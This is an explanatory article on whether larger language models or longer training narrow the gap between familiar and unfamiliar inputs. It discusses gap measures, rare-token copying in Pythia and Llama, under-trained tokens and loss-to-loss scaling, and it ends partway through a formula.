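# Can larger language models or longer training close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs?

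## What the gap is and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do better on inputs that resemble their training text than on inputs that do not. Researchers call this difference the ID–OOD gap, from "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". Much of the progress in language models has come from making them larger and training them for longer, but it is an open question how far that also closes the gap. In some experiments the gap shrinks steadily with scale, while in others it shrinks for a while and then stops.

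A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set by training. A small model has millions of parameters, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. In each training step, the training software runs the model on a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers test the same model at different points in training.

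The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × the sum, over all n tokens, of ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. Figures in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) for Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, give a feel for the scale. Its loss was 11.04 nats after two steps, no better than guessing blindly among the 50,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. After 1,000 steps it was 5.43, as good as a blind guess among 229 tokens, and after 2,000 steps 4.71, as good as a blind guess among 111. Pythia is a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released for study. Researchers on scaling use it a great deal because, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes, the architecture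 is consistent across sizes and the checkpoints are public and closely spaced.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a company trains a model to sort customers' reviews of software into praise and complaints, and holds some of the reviews out of training. The held-out reviews are in-distribution (ID) because they were collected from the same source and in the same way as the training data. Reviews of cosmetics are out-of-distribution (OOD) because they differ systematically from the training data. They use different vocabulary, and some phrases change from complaint to praise. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about a program but praise for a mascara. That example comes from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 400 papers.

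The same review defines the distinction formally. The probability of meeting an input x with the right output y is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) describes which inputs turn up and p(y|x) describes which answers are right for them. A test is in-distribution if both factors match the training data. If only p(x) changes, so that the inputs are new but the rule for answering them is the same, the change is a covariate shift. If p(y|x) changes, as with the mascara, it is a label shift. Under covariate shift, a model that had learned the rule should still answer correctly, so a low score is evidence that it learned something narrower. Under label shift, it is unclear what counts as a good answer, because the training data and the test contradict each other.

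"Out of distribution" covers several kinds of difference between training and test data. The test may use tokens that are rare in the training data, or text from another source, such as medical papers after training on news. It may combine familiar parts in a new way. *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (Hosseini, Vani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who understands "green plate", "black plate" and "green vase" and then meets "black vase". The test problems may be longer than any in training. A cue that worked in training may also stop working, as when a model has learned to take the word "not" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. A model can handle one of these differences and fail at another, so no single score can describe its out-of-distribution performance.

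Shifts vary in size as much as in kind. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), one task asks which book a passage comes from. The ID passages have 10 to 64 words, and a passage of 128 words counts as OOD. Larger shifts include a move to a different language or to highly specialised jargon, where the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can drop abruptly. The point of comparison can also be the prompt rather than the text a model first trained on. Hosseini and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and count a question as ID if it comes from the same part of the dataset as those examples, and as OOD otherwise.

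All this requires inspecting the training data, which nobody outside the company can do for most of the best-known models. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) note in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that the developers of the GPT and LLaMA families have not disclosed theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data was among the things companies were most secretive about. The index also added new questions and companies that year, which may explain part of the fall. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. California and the European Union now require summaries of what training datasets contain, as Orr (2026) describes in *What Training Dataset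 Transparency Mandates Hide*, but a summary cannot establish whether the data included a particular test question or a close paraphrase of it.

Many researchers simply assume that their test is OOD. Hupkes and colleagues call this "assumed shift" and include BIG-bench in the category, a large collection of test tasks that researchers ran on models with private training data. When the assumption is wrong, the measured gap tends to be too small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

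Models with public training data allow cleaner measurements. Pythia's training text and tokenizer are both open, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) could count how often each token occurred in that text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, then inserts typos. The stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so the typos are new to the model. But the model is tiny, and throughout this subject the gap is easiest to define in small models, which are least like the ones people use.

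### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the absolute gap:

absolute gap = ID score − OOD score

The relative gap, which Hosseini and colleagues use, is the share of the ID score that disappears:

relative gap = (ID score − OOD score) / ID score

For tests scored by loss, where lower is better, the order turns round:

loss difference = OOD loss − ID loss

A loss difference of 0.7 nats means that the model gives the correct token, on average, about half the probability in unfamiliar text that it gives in familiar text. Part of this difference may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity, because some text is harder for any model to predict. A list of telephone numbers, for example, is harder to predict than a nursery rhyme. The change in the loss difference as models grow is therefore more informative than its size at any one model size.

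(Learning theorists also speak of a "generalisation gap", but they mean the difference between scores on the training data and on new data of the same kind.)

The absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions. In *StepJEPA*, Elshabrawy, Utiyama and Aji (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles in which quantities depend on one another, so solving them takes several operations in the right order. Their method also penalises errors, during training, in predicting a compact internal encoding of the next reasoning step. The training puzzles needed three to six operations. The test had 500 puzzles in that range and 500 that needed ten.

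| Model size | ID accuracy | Accuracy at 10 operations | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 34.2% | 6.6% | 27.6 points | 81% |
| 34 million | 79.2% | 9.8% | 69.4 points | 88% |
| 48 million | 86.4% | 12.6% | 73.8 points | 85% |
| 124 million (GPT-2) | 89.6% | 35.2% | 54.4 points | 61% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the absolute gap roughly doubles while the relative gap falls by a quarter, so whether scale helps depends on which measure is used. The absolute gap can never exceed the ID score, so a weak model cannot have a large one. The 19-million-parameter model had an ID score of 34.2 points and a gap of 27.6, and a model that got everything wrong would have no gap. The relative gap corrects for this limit, so it is usually the better guide when comparing weak and strong models.

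The relative gap can also hide a large improvement. Hosseini and colleagues tested two sizes of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on turning commands such as "walk thrice" into sequences of actions. The relative gaps were similar, but the larger model got 16% of the OOD cases right and the smaller one 2%. Neither measure is reliable without the OOD score.

The models in the StepJEPA table also differ in more than size. The three smaller ones belong to one family, while the largest is GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with different pretraining text, a different tokenizer and a different way of encoding word order. The listed sizes are not comparable either, because the figures for the smaller models leave out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the figure for GPT-2 includes them. With those parameters counted, the model in the third row has 99 million parameters and GPT-2 has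 124 million. Accuracy at ten operations nearly triples between the two, which is hard to attribute to a size increase of about a quarter.

Within the smaller family, the relative gap is 81%, 88% and 85% as model size increases. With 500 puzzles per test, each figure has a standard error of two to four points, so it is fair to call the gap flat. Accuracy at ten operations does rise slightly with size inside the family, which fits Elshabrawy and colleagues' description of smooth scaling with steady gains, but the share of performance lost does not fall steadily. For comparison, they also trained the models to write out their reasoning in words. In those runs, accuracy at ten operations *fell* with size inside the smaller family, from 17.6% to 15.8% to 9.4%, before jumping to 31.4% with GPT-2.

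OOD scores vary more by chance than ID scores do. Elshabrawy and colleagues trained GPT-2 with written reasoning three times, each with a different seed, the random number that sets things like the order of the data. ID accuracy ranged only from 96.8% to 97.8%, but on puzzles with eight operations the three runs scored 60.4%, 60.6% and 46.2%. The bottom row of the table comes from a single run.

### More steps or more data

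Vocabulary parameters aside, "a larger model" is a fairly clear idea, but "more training" can mean more updates, more text, or both. In pretraining, the usual first phase of training, the developer goes through a huge body of text roughly once. Each Pythia step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoint at step 2,000 has had twice as many updates as the one at step 1,000 and has also been trained on about 2.1 billion more tokens of mostly new text. Comparing the two checkpoints cannot separate the effect of the extra updates from that of the extra text. Niu and colleagues therefore treat Pythia's checkpoints as stages in the amount of data as well as in time. If a gap narrows between two such checkpoints, the reason may be that a word that had occurred ten times has now occurred twenty times and is less unfamiliar.

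In other experiments, training for more steps means repeating the same data. Elshabrawy and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model on the same 9,000 logic problems for 40 passes of 71 steps each. The answers are true or false, so guessing gets half of them right. Accuracy on validation problems outside the training set was 52% after 25 passes, 82% after 28 and 100% after 31. This kind of late, sudden generalisation is called grokking. Anyone who had stopped the run after 25 passes would have concluded that the model could not learn the task. But repetition alone was not enough. The run also used an extra training term, and without it the same model stayed near chance through all 40 passes, while its loss on the training problems kept falling.

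A checkpoint from the middle of a long run also differs from the final checkpoint of a short run. Developers usually make the updates smaller towards the end of training, and the loss tends to drop during that stage.

People expect more scale to help because of scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to earlier training runs, that predict a model's loss from its scale. The blog post *scaling laws* gives the form that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020: L(x) ∼ x^(−α), where x is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of computation, each with its own exponent α. This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. If α were 0.1, every doubling of x would cut the loss by about 7%. Returns diminish, but predictably. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) takes this to be the ordinary sense in which such laws are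 effective.

### Capability limits and training artefacts

The ID and OOD losses can both keep falling with scale while a gap remains between them. Suppose the ID loss follows a + b·x^(−α) and the OOD loss follows c + d·x^(−β), where x is scale and a and c are the floors that the losses approach. As x grows, the gap approaches c − a, which is above zero if c is larger than a.

The gap could be a capability limit, meaning that it remains however much developers enlarge the same architecture or extend its training on the same kind of data. Or it could be a training artefact, which comes from a particular choice in training, such as the data mix, schedule or tokenizer, and disappears when that choice changes. Niu and colleagues argue for something close to a limit in copying rare tokens, where the gap in Pythia stops shrinking at around step 20,000. Every claim of a limit is an extrapolation,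 because researchers can't test unlimited model sizes or training times.

The definition of a limit also holds the recipe fixed, so a gap can be a limit for one recipe and vanish under another. Changing the recipe can also narrow a gap without closing it. When Elshabrawy and colleagues removed only their extra training term from the GPT-2 runs, keeping the same model and data, the relative gap at eight operations rose from 33% to 63%. At ten operations, the choice of measure again affects the result. The absolute gap is about 55 points with or without the term, even though accuracy is 35.2% with it and 18.6% without it.

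Their maze experiments are more striking because the choice that hurt performance, starting from a pretrained model, seems sensible. They trained a model of 164 million parameters to trace shortest paths of 4 to 12 cells, then tested it on paths of 16 to 20. Starting from random parameters, the model averaged 98.6% on the familiar lengths and 74.2% on the longer ones. Starting from a version already trained on ordinary web text, it averaged 83.9% and 26.8%. In two of the three pretrained runs, the model tended to stop early, near the longest path length in its training data. A researcher who had only the pretrained runs would see a relative drop of 68% and might well attribute it to the architecture, although the same architecture drops 25% when it starts from random parameters. For this reason, *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), which measures how strongly models favour tokens that have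 already appeared in their context, repeats its tests on a second family of models. The levels of this preference differed between the families but the trends with size agreed, so the paper tentatively attributes the levels to training details and the trends to the architecture.

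## Copying sequences of rare tokens

Repeating a sequence from earlier in the input is one of the simplest things a language model can do. Niu and colleagues found that models copy rare tokens less well than common ones. In one of the firmest claims about the limits of scaling, they concluded that this gap "cannot be bridged by simply scaling up the model", in size or in training time.

Copying is a basic form of in-context learning, in which a model does a task using material in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Long random strings of tokens make a clean test of copying because they almost certainly don't appear in the training text, so a model can't complete them from memory.

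### How a model copies

Most current language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads learn to copy. Suppose token A is followed by token B in a text, and A appears again later. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how a model can predict B in two steps. First, a head in an early layer stores a record at B's position that the previous token was A. Then a head in a later layer, working at the second A, finds the position whose record matches A, which is B's, and makes B more probable as the next token. The process needs two layers because B and the second A initially share no information. Ordinary training on next-token prediction is enough to produce it.

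Researchers call the later head an induction head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads as those that raise the likelihood of B when the model gets a repeated sequence of completely random tokens. They argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, and held that models complete the pattern "regardless of what A and B are". If that were literally true, copying would work equally well for common and rare tokens, and there would be no gap for scale to close.

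### The copying test

Niu and colleagues call their task literal sequence copying. The prompt contains a pattern, a target token, some filler and then the pattern again, and the model should produce the target. In their example the prompt is

Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node

and the right continuation is "struction". The pattern is "Category 40 ids node" and the filler is "Yolk yes". A model scores a point if the target is its single most probable next token, and each test has 1,000 prompts. This asks for more than Olsson and colleagues' definition does. A head that doubles the probability of the target counts as an induction head even if some other token remains more probable, whereas in this test the model would fail.

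To compare common tokens with rare ones, the researchers used each token's index, which is its number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, because counting how often each token occurred in such large bodies of training text takes a great deal of computation. Pythia and Llama, Meta's family of models, both use tokenizers built with byte pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes, merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. If "t" and "h" are the most common neighbours, "th" gets the next free number, and a later merge may join "th" and "e" into "the". Frequent sequences merge early and get low numbers, so a high number suggests a rare token.

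Niu and colleagues split Pythia's 50,277 tokens by token number into 51 ranges of up to 1,000 tokens each. They built a separate test from each range, with ten tokens in the pattern and ten in the filler. They treat the low-numbered ranges as in-distribution and the high-numbered ones as "off-distribution", their term for OOD. The tokens are in random order, so even the common ones appear in sequences unlike normal text. The ranges are meant to differ only in how often their tokens appeared in training. As a control, the researchers also ran the test on common whole words from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English.

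The two smallest Pythia models do poorly on the task. On the common words, the 70-million-parameter model scored 4.8% and the 160-million-parameter model 51.8%, while the 410-million-parameter model scored 99.3%. The study of training over time therefore covers the six sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

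### Narrowing, then a plateau

Up to step 512, the 12-billion-parameter model copies almost nothing, although at some checkpoints it gets between 0.1% and 0.8% of prompts right in the most common ranges. By step 1,000 it can copy mainly common tokens, and the gap is at its largest. The gap narrows considerably between steps 2,000 and 4,000 as the model gets better at copying rare tokens. It then shrinks more slowly until about step 20,000 and stays roughly level, above zero, to the end of training. All six model sizes show the same pattern, with gaps of similar size.

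Niu and colleagues also computed the correlation between a range's accuracy and its place in the numbering. When copying first appears, the correlation is about −0.95, so accuracy falls almost in a straight line as the index rises. The correlation weakens to about −0.7 by step 20,000 and stays there. At the final checkpoint, it is −0.70 for the models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 for the largest model.

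Accuracy can make gradual learning look sudden, because a target that rises from tenth most probable to second still scores nothing. So the researchers repeated part of the analysis with the logarithm of the probability given to the target. Common tokens were again ahead of rare ones. The log probability declined at first, then jumped between steps 512 and 1,000, which they suggest is when the induction heads form. These curves cover only the early training of the largest model, so they don't show whether the later plateau would also appear in log probability, which has more room to improve once accuracy is high.

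Some evidence comes from the matrix that the same model uses at the end of its computation to turn an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Niu and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split this matrix into 5,120 independent directions, then measured how much each direction alone raised the score of the right answer. The effect of the strongest direction peaked at around step 1,000, when the gap is widest. The number of directions with an effect above a threshold peaked at around step 20,000, when the gap levels off. Niu and colleagues think the timing is not a coincidence. But the evidence for a link is weak, because two curves can turn at the same time without a common cause, and the analysis did not compare common tokens with rare ones.

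Their main inference is that neither small model size nor too little training can be the cause, because the gap appears at every size and stops shrinking at about step 20,000. They conclude that the gap is fundamental to how language models generalise, and that in-context learning is neither recitation of the training text nor a symbolic algorithm that treats all tokens alike. They also conjecture that there is a theoretical upper bound on what a model can learn from its prompt alone.

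Considerable evidence supports this. Between steps 20,000 and 143,000, the training text grows from about 42 billion tokens to about 300 billion, so a typical rare token has occurred seven times as often by the end. The largest of the six models has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models were also still learning in general. When Niu and colleagues gave them a few translated words in the prompt and asked for another, accuracy rose with model size and kept rising well into the later stages of training.

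But the comparison across sizes varies only the number of parameters. All six models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards for a model with 12 billion parameters. The learning rate, which sets how large each update is, also falls over the run. Under the usual cosine schedule, it would still have been above 90% of its peak at step 20,000, so this decay is a poor explanation for why the gap stopped shrinking when it did. It might help explain why so little changed in the next 100,000 steps.

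### How large the gap is

Niu and colleagues plot the gap as curves but don't give a number for its final size in their text or tables. The numbers they report are mostly correlations, which don't measure the size of a gap. If accuracy fell in even steps from 99.9% in the most common range to 99.8% in the rarest, the correlation would be a perfect −1 even though the gap would be only 0.1 percentage points.

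A small decline in accuracy can give the same correlation as a large one. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 prompts, so at a true accuracy of 99% it has a standard error of about 0.3 points. With that noise, a steady decline of only one point across the 51 ranges would give a correlation of about −0.7, the value at which Pythia settles. A decline of 20 points could give the same correlation if neighbouring ranges also differed for unrelated reasons. The drop in the correlation's strength from 0.95 to 0.7 therefore does not show how much of the gap closed. The p-values, around one in a hundred million, rule out chance as an explanation for the trend but do not measure its size.

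The curves use two measures. One is the accuracy in the best range minus the accuracy in the worst. It cannot be negative, and with 51 noisy scores it will almost always be positive. If frequency had no effect and every range had a true accuracy of 99%, the difference would still average about 1.4 points. We should therefore expect any model to plateau slightly above zero on this measure.

The other measure, accuracy in the lowest-numbered range minus accuracy in the highest, avoids that problem but depends heavily on which tokens those two ranges contain. The highest range, from 50,000 upwards, has only 277 tokens, including runs of spaces that the tokenizer's developers added by hand. The lowest range includes the single bytes that the merging started from, which have low numbers no matter how rare they are.

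*FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures how rare words affect models' performance on grammar. It tests whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, with either common or very rare words in the same structures. Rare words tend to split into more tokens, which could itself make a sentence harder, so the paper also compares sentences with the same number of tokens. Accuracy was still lower with the rare words for every model, by 2.7 points on average, although only about a fifth of the sentence pairs could be matched this way. But all seven base models did better with rare words when a relative clause separated a subject from its verb, as in "the keys that the man lost are here". The paper suggests that common words bring misleading associations. Since rarity can hurt in one task and help in another, a gap in copying need not carry over to other tasks.

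### What makes a token rare

A token's index is a better guide to its frequency for Pythia than for most models. Land and Bartolo report in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) that Pythia's tokenizer learned its merges from the Pile, the same text the models trained on. Even so, a token can have a low index and hardly ever occur, because byte pair encoding keeps every intermediate piece it makes while building a longer token. One such piece in Pythia's vocabulary is "affidav". Once "affidavit" has its own token, the tokenizer uses that instead, and "affidav" almost disappears from the training text.

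The control test also suggests that token frequency doesn't fully explain how accurately the models copy. The six models scored between 98.6% and 99.9% on whole words from the Brown corpus, and each did better on these than on any of the 51 ranges, even those with the most common tokens. If only frequency mattered, the models should have copied the most common tokens about as well as ordinary words. Whole words seem to have some further advantage over fragments, punctuation and bytes.

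Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, offer a possible reason. They found that models have two sets of copying heads that work independently, one for single tokens and one for whole lexical units, such as a word made up of several tokens. When they disabled the single-token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Meaningless strings depend on the single-token heads, while real words may benefit from both sets. Low-numbered ranges contain more ordinary words and high-numbered ranges more odd fragments, so part of the apparent effect of frequency could come from whether the tokens are real words.

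The least familiar tokens are those that almost never appear in training, which Land and Bartolo call under-trained. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that made some later models behave strangely. To find others, they looked at the vectors that represent each token inside a model. In most models, each token has one vector for reading it as input and another for producing it as output. If a token never occurs in training, its input vector receives no useful updates, while its output vector changes in a way that lowers the token's score, because every training step in which the token is not the answer pushes that score down. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by how strongly their vectors showed these signs, then tested the top 2% with repetitive prompts that would make the model repeat any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed as under-trained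 if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts.

This mechanism can produce the plateau that Niu and colleagues observed. If a token never occurs in the training text, longer training provides no examples of it and only lowers the token's output score further. A model will therefore keep losing the same few points on any range that contains such tokens, regardless of its size or how long it is trained. The copying test also closely resembles Land and Bartolo's prompts, since both ask a model to repeat something from its input.

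Under-trained tokens are common enough to explain a gap of a point or two, but not one of twenty. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 among the 993 tokens they tested in a Pythia model with nearly seven billion parameters. Even if all 14 fell in one block of 1,000, they would be the target in only 1.4% of that block's prompts and would spoil the pattern in some others.

The true contribution may be larger. Land and Bartolo left out tokens that stand for part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. In OLMo, an open model family that uses the same tokenizer as Pythia, such exclusions removed about 700 of the 50,280 tokens. Niu and colleagues drew tokens directly from each block of numbers, so their prompts could include the excluded kinds. The 1% threshold is also strict. In OLMo, where Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred, the signs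 of poor training followed the counts across ten orders of magnitude, with no sharp line between trained and under-trained tokens. A token that is much better trained than SolidGoldMagikarp can still be hard for a model to produce.

The number of confirmed tokens depends far more on the tokenizer and the training data than on model size. OLMo has 178 and Pythia has 14, because OLMo uses Pythia's tokenizer but was trained on different text. Similarly, GPT-2 XL has 67, while GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on other data, has 200. Size has no consistent effect. From the smaller model to the larger, the count falls from 556 to 462 in Llama 3 and from 3,161 to 800 in Google's Gemma, but rises from 20 to 32 in Llama 2. Land and Bartolo conclude that, apart from vocabulary size, the most important factor seems to be whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar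 text. A gap caused by these tokens can therefore persist after a large increase in scale and still be a training artefact, because a developer can remove much of it by building a tokenizer that better matches the model's training data.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a follow-up from the same laboratory as Niu and colleagues' study, supports the idea that the difficulty comes more from the tokens than from the copying procedure. It sorts tokens into four bands by their actual counts in the Pile, which removes the doubts about the index. For each band, it looks for the copying circuit, the small set of connections in the model that is enough to do the task. Repeated runs on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 75 circuits. Those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Connections found with one band also worked for the others, although each band at first seemed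 to have its own circuit. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal states between common and rare tokens without disrupting the computation.

If models had learned to copy common tokens by one method and rare tokens by a worse one, these swaps should have failed. The result fits better with a single procedure that receives poorer input when a token is rare. This partly supports Olsson and colleagues, because the procedure looks general even though it succeeds less often on rare tokens. The study did not look for differences at the level of individual token positions or of features within a component, so models might still process rare tokens differently at a finer scale.

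In Niu and colleagues' frequency test, the pattern and the target come from the same frequency range, so a model could fail either because it does not recognise the repeated pattern or because it cannot produce the target. Testing a rare pattern with a common target would separate these two explanations. If accuracy recovered, the weakness would lie in the output vectors, and the model would be finding the earlier occurrence as Olsson and colleagues described.

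### What the Llama models add

Niu and colleagues ran the same tests on four Llama models and found the same frequency trend. Over the first 100,000 tokens of the vocabulary, the correlation between accuracy and index is −0.89 for Llama 3.2 1B (one billion parameters), −0.74 for Llama 3.2 3B and −0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation is weaker in the larger models, but as with Pythia, it is a poor measure of the gap's size. The appendix plots the accuracies by range without printing the values, so the tables don't show whether the gap itself is smaller in Llama.

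The plot shows accuracy dropping sharply at token 100,000, exactly where Meta's additions to the vocabulary begin. Llama's vocabulary combines about 100,000 tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer with 28,000 that Meta added, mostly for languages other than English. Frequency in general does not explain a sharp drop at the boundary between these two sources. Land and Bartolo found several badly under-trained tokens among Meta's additions.

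Llama's results are more informative on a harder version of the task, which tests Niu and colleagues' other claim about scaling. In this version, the pattern appears twice, interrupted by different tokens each time. In their example, the prompt begins "Category 40 ids Garlic right node struction" and, after some filler, ends "Category 40 ids total Content node". The answer is still "struction", but the model has to ignore "Garlic right" and "total Content". The pattern and the filler are ten tokens each. The tokens are all common words, so the results concern the task's difficulty, not the frequency gap.

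| Model | No interruption | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 98.4% | 64.9% | 45.2% |
| Pythia 1B | 99.3% | 71.9% | 55.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 99.6% | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 99.8% | 74.1% | 58.9% |
| Pythia 12B | 99.9% | 84.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 96.6% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 100.0% | 93.2% | 73.0% |

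Niu and colleagues found that accuracy on easier and harder versions rises and falls at the same training steps, and a statistical test confirmed that the curves move together over the long run. They concluded from this that neither further training nor more parameters is likely to remove the difference between versions. However, the results in their own table suggest otherwise. With a five-token interruption, accuracy drops by 33.5 points in the smallest Pythia model shown and by 15.5 in the largest. The improvement is uneven, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model does better than both larger ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a twelfth of the parameters of the largest Pythia, the drop is only 3.4 points.

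So a gap that looked stable during Pythia's training is much smaller in the Llama models, which shows that a plateau in Pythia may not hold for other transformers. It is hard to tell what reduced the gap, because Meta trained the Llama models on trillions of tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, and also used different data, a different tokenizer and a somewhat different architecture. Llama is not better on every test. In one, the prompt shows several short lists and the model has to learn which position to copy from. When the right answer was the first of four tokens, Llama 3.2 1B scored 34.9% and the largest Pythia model scored 77.8%.

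The bottom row of the table shows the Instruct model, which is Llama 3.1 8B after further training to follow instructions, with the same architecture and number of parameters. With the ten-token interruption, this extra training lowers accuracy from 93.7% to 73.0%. Accuracy falls even more, from 92.0% to 39.6%, when the pattern is a single token with ten tokens of filler, which is the plain case of A, B and A again. The correlation between accuracy and index also strengthens, from −0.63 to −0.94.

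Instruction training probably did not destroy the ability to copy, because the Instruct model still scores 100% when the whole ten-token pattern repeats. More likely, it made the model less prone to continue a random string on slight evidence. In ordinary text, a repeated word is often followed by a different word the second time, so always copying would be a mistake. The test therefore measures both a model's ability to copy and its tendency to do so, and training can change that tendency without any change of scale. This could affect rare tokens in particular, since they start with a low probability and need a larger increase to become the most probable answer.

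### Changing how a model learns its tokens

If a model handles rare tokens poorly because it has learned too little about each one, making it depend less on such knowledge might help. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tries this on an artificial task in which a model can work out a token's part of speech either from the prompt or from stored knowledge of that token. The researchers reset all the token vectors to random values at regular intervals during training. Each reset makes the stored knowledge useless, so the model has to rely on the prompt. The model also meets a new set of vectors after every reset, so unfamiliar vectors become ID inputs instead of OOD ones.

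On that task, resetting the vectors for part of the training restored performance on rare, under-trained and completely unseen tokens, although performance dipped after every reset. With one very uneven distribution of tokens, the model needed almost 60,000 steps before it relied more on the prompt than on stored knowledge for common tokens. The experiment is very different from web-scale pretraining, where a model mostly needs knowledge about individual words. But it shows that a transformer can handle tokens it has never seen if its training encourages it to learn how. This weakens the case that poor performance on rare tokens is a property of the architecture.

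Developers can also change the architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a separate copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. The models were tested on a random sequence followed by an exact repeat, with the loss measured on the repeat. The modified models copied better than standard ones, even though the rest of the network had fewer induction heads. For sequences of 128 tokens, it had 4, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models, because the added component had taken over most of the copying. A component that copies tokens directly might treat common and rare tokens more equally than a learned procedure that depends on well-trained vectors, but the test reports one loss for the whole random sequence, not separate losses for common and rare tokens.

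## Predicting text from a different source

Strings of random tokens make a clean but artificial test. A more ordinary test is to train a model on one body of text, such as web pages, and measure its loss on another, such as books. A model's loss on familiar text predicts its loss on unfamiliar text quite well, whatever the model's size. The relationship between the two losses varies mainly with the training data.

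### A roughly constant offset

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting vocabulary parameters. They measured the loss on held-out WebText2 pages and on four other sources: two collections of books, English Wikipedia, and Common Crawl, a broad sample of the web.

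As the models grew, the loss on every source fell smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues describe the gap between WebText2 and the other sources as "a roughly constant offset in the loss" in their summary, and as a "small and very slowly growing offset" in the plot's caption. So if the gap changed at all, it widened slightly.

Longer training had no separate effect on how well models predicted text from other sources. The researchers compared fully trained models of many sizes with one large model at successive points in its training. Models with the same loss on WebText2 had about the same loss on the other sources, whether they were small and fully trained or large and only partly trained. Among models of about 1.5 billion parameters, depth made no difference either.

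A constant offset in loss can look like a shrinking gap or a growing one, depending on the measure. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of tokens among which a blind guess would do equally well. Suppose the offset stays at 0.5 nats while the loss on familiar text falls from 3.0 to 2.0:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on familiar and unfamiliar text | 3.0 and 3.5 | 2.0 and 2.5 |
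| Perplexity on familiar and unfamiliar text | 20.1 and 33.1 | 7.4 and 12.2 |
| Difference in perplexity | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Ratio of perplexities | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Offset as a share of the familiar loss | 17% | 25% |

The difference in perplexity falls by almost two thirds, the ratio doesn't change, and the offset's share of the loss grows by half. The ratio is the easiest to interpret. At both points, the model gives the correct token in unfamiliar text about 61% of the probability it gives the correct token in familiar text.

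Kaplan and colleagues also report that the losses on the other sources follow power laws in model size, with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2, about 0.076. Identical exponents would strictly conflict with a constant offset, because the ratio of the two losses would stay constant and the difference between them would shrink as both fell. To keep an offset of 0.5 nats at a familiar loss of 3.0, the exponent for the unfamiliar text would have to be about 0.065. That is still nearly the same exponent, so a small difference can determine whether the gap shrinks, holds or grows. Any such trend would appear slowly, since bringing the loss from 3.0 down to 2.0 at this rate takes about 200 times as many parameters.

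### Loss-to-loss scaling laws

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied the relationship on a wider range of text. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. One of the datasets consisted entirely of code, while others had little or none. They then tested each model on the other datasets. When they plotted the loss on the training source against the loss on a new source, the models fell along a smooth curve:

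L_new ≈ K · (L_home − E_home)^κ + E_new

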